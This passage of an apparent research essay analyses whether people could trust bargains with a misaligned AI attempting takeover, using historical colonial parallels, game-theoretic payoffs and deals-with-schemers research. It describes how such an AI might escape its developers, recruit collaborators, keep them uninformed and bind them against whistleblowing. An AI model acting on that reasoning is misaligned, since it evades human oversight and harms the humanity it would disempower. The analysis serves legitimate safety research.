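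Human governments are the more obvious alternative. A government could offer an AI's collaborators a pardon and a large reward for changing sides. That offer would be worth most before the takeover, while the government could still keep its promises. Once governments had lost power, collaborators might have nobody else to work for, just as the Creeks had nobody else when Britain gave up on the Gulf coast.

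Any payment would go mainly to people who controlled something the AI could not get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls such an input stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else comes to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier. The owner of a chip factory might do very well while the factory's technicians got ordinary wages. Similarly, Tlaxcala's nobles and the landlords of Oudh did better than their tenants because the conquerors found them useful for controlling everyone else.

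### Who would enforce the promise

Tlaxcala could complain about the conquerors to the Spanish king, Charles V. He had his own reasons to keep settlers in check, and the conquerors needed him because he could grant or revoke titles, land and offices. Even Cortés, who had begun his expedition against orders, eventually wanted the king's approval. An AI that had escaped its developers would have no obvious reason to want their approval, so its human collaborators might not gain any leverage by complaining to them.

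Courts could enforce an AI's promises if they had some control over its property. *How to Count AIs* proposes corporations run by AI systems, which would give those systems a legal identity that lets them hold resources. A plumber or programmer could presumably sue such a company for unpaid wages. The paper also describes how the company could use an AI it did not trust, by giving it narrow permissions and a small share of resources to spend as it liked. A misaligned AI could employ people on the same terms, and it would then owe each of them very little at any one time.

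No court would enforce a deal to help an AI overthrow the government, and after the overthrow the courts would be either gone or under the AI's control. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge a version of this problem. They don't think people and AI systems could make a binding contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach "there would be no one left in the aftermath to sue".

A second AI might be strong enough to act as judge, but Mohseni objects that everything would then depend on whether this AI cared about people. Alternatively, the first AI might have an internal constraint that makes it keep its promises, which is a form of alignment. In both cases, law alone would not be enough. The Spanish example is a little more encouraging, because the king's distrust of the settlers was enough to make him useful to the Tlaxcalans, whether or not he was fond of them. An AI that wanted to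 weaken a rival might likewise uphold human claims against it, at least while the rivalry lasted.

### Why an AI might keep its bargains

Salib and Goldstein give the most detailed argument that self-interest could be enough. They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue, as corporations can, so that both sides would have more to gain from trading than from fighting.

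The analysis begins with a game in which each of two sides can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they fight even though both would prefer peace.

Contracts add the option of a small trade that earns each side 3. An attack can win at most 5,000 and ends the game, whereas the two sides can trade repeatedly. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

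These payoffs are invented, and the result depends on how patient the AI is. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and say that in general it would just mean more trades. That holds only if the discount is very slight. If each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking at once is better. A patient AI might discount the future very little, but one that expected its developers to shut it down soon would discount it heavily.

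The trade also has to stay worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein argue that it could, even after AI is better than people at everything. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays a slower accountant $300 to do it because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI might hire people to look after its servers if doing the job itself would take computing power away from more valuable work.

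Unlike the lawyer, the AI could copy itself, so its time would not be the scarce resource. If chips were scarce, people could still be useful, because they don't need chips to live. But they do need energy, so an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark". They accept that legal rights would do little good once this kind of advantage ran out. They would also deny AI systems a right to reproduce, partly because large numbers of cooperating copies could upset the incentives for peace.

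Mohseni replies that people must add more value than they need to live on, and that they will still compete with one another to supply it. This seems right for wages. The trading argument applies much less to collaborators in Tlaxcala's position, who help with the conquest first and expect the reward later.

An AI could keep larger promises to protect its reputation while the takeover was still going on. If Kokotajlo is right that each victory brings in the allies for the next one, an AI that cheated its first helpers would find the next ones harder to recruit. It would therefore have a reason to behave well, but only until the last ally had joined. The United States could safely ignore General Miles's warning about bad faith in 1886 because it had few wars with Native nations left to fight.

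Collaborators might also be cheap to pay, because there could be so few of them. This works if the AI has at least some concern for their welfare. Let *α* be the weight that it puts on their welfare, and 1 − *α* the weight on its own goal. In Mohseni's units, restoring people to the life they had before AI is worth about 0.63. Suppose that all the world's resources would be worth 100 to the AI's own goal, and that the promised payment takes a fraction *x* of them. The AI prefers to pay if

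$$0.63\,\alpha > 100\,x\,(1-\alpha).$$

For the AI to give a tenth of the resources to all of humanity, *α* has to be above 0.94, so the AI must care about people far more than about anything else, but for it to give a millionth to a handful of collaborators, *α* only has to be above about 0.0002. The exact numbers depend on the units, and Mohseni wrote the formula for all of humanity, whereas I have applied it to a few people. The numbers still show why a slightly kind AI might reward its collaborators lavishly and do nothing for anyone else. An AI with no concern for its collaborators would not give them even a millionth.

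### What offers to AI systems suggest about promises

Some safety researchers want to strike the reverse bargain, in which humans pay a misaligned AI for help, such as revealing its own misbehaviour, while it is still too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* treats credible commitment as a basic obstacle. An AI that doubts people will pay needs better terms.

Human collaborators would need better terms too, and a strong AI could not offer them honestly. People who expect 10 if they refuse, and who see an even chance that the AI will pay, should not help for a promise of less than 20. But the AI expects 80 alone, so paying them 20 out of 100 leaves it no better off than working without them. If they think payment is any less likely, no honest offer can satisfy them. Cortés expected only 20 alone and could have promised up to 80, so his allies could trust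 him much less and still have reason to accept.

A dishonest AI could promise any amount, so the collaborators in this example should worry more about an offer of 30 than an offer of 15. An offer of 30 is more than their help is worth to the AI. Real collaborators could seldom calculate this, but they should be suspicious of an offer that is clearly out of proportion to the help requested, such as control of a country in return for a password.

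*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests concentrating on deals that both sides can complete and check soon, instead of trying to make long-term promises believable. A human collaborator should likewise ask for payment in advance or in stages, as the sepoys received with their monthly wages. Money would be a poor advance payment if the takeover was going to make it worthless, but a collaborator might ask for control of something physical. Tlaxcala made a demand of this kind when it claimed that Cortés had promised it the fortress in Mexico City.

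Trust also requires a record of honesty. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that AI systems are poorly placed to judge human offers, because people control so much of what they see. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes that companies say in advance when they intend to be honest, so that there is a public record for future models to find. People could have the same trouble judging offers from a much more capable AI, since it might control much of what they read and saw. Kokotajlo thought it had helped the conquistadors that they "knew when they could get away with breaking their word".

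A few researchers have tried making small deals with AI. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who led Anthropic's work on model welfare. They gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it did not want to do, in some cases with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. It accepted more than three-quarters of the time, and the researchers paid the $4,000. The money made no more difference to its behaviour than a chance to take its objections to Fish. The payment is evidence that people sometimes keep such promises, but only weak evidence that anyone would keep one worth billions.

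The same article raises the question of whether a deal made in one conversation binds the underlying model or its other copies. A human collaborator would have to ask this too, because one copy's promise might not bind the others, and the collaborator would have no record like the cabildo minutes to show them.

### A collaborator who could expose the AI

In the example so far, the AI could expect 80 by acting alone. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that many classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many ways. If that assumption is wrong, an AI faces much harder choices. Acting alone, it might expect something closer to Cortés's 20 than to 80, and its collaborators could then ask for a great deal.

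A few well-placed people could have even more bargaining power than that. Suppose that an AI needs one engineer to give it access to computers outside its developer's control. If she refuses and keeps quiet, it can look for another way and still expects 80. If she refuses and tells the developer, the developer may shut it down, so suppose that it then expects only 5. An even split would give her

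$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 + 10 - 5) = 52.5,$$

which is more than the 45 of Cortés's ally. If a government would reward her with 40 for reporting the AI, her share rises to 67.5.

Hardly any sepoy had this kind of power. The Company already knew that its soldiers were unhappy, and it treated one man who refused an order as a disciplinary case. The engineer does not have to organise a regiment, because one person with good evidence can be enough to expose the AI. Competition would not reduce what she can demand in the usual way, because once the AI approaches a second engineer, it needs both of them to keep quiet. The nearest historical parallel is Tlaxcala in the summer of 1520, when its people could have killed the wounded Spaniards in their houses.

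An AI that understood this would tell as few people as possible what it was doing. Most of its helpers might think they were working for an ordinary company, so they would not know they had a secret to bargain with. The engineer would also have less bargaining power once she had helped, because exposing the AI would mean confessing to what she had done. The ringleaders of 1857 seem to have killed Europeans partly to bind their comrades in this way. Forethought points out that an AI able to develop weapons by itself would have no human workers to blow the whistle.

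Her bargaining power would last only while somebody could still stop the AI. To keep it longer, people would need a way to hurt the AI even after it had won. Salib and Goldstein mention one possibility, a "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources the AI valued if it took over. Mohseni agrees that once the AI no longer needs people, their only bargaining power is the ability to harm it. He adds that the damage must stay large compared with what the AI can produce, so a system that could ruin an AI with one data centre might barely affect an AI with a thousand.

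The AI might also not want much from people. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals usually settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if a bargain failed, as long as the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. He doubts that an AI with unlimited goals would leave people's property alone, because it could find a use for any land, energy or materials they had. If it did, collaborators might get no reward, but they could keep what they owned. The friendly Creeks could not keep their land, because Jackson wanted it whether or not he needed their soldiers.
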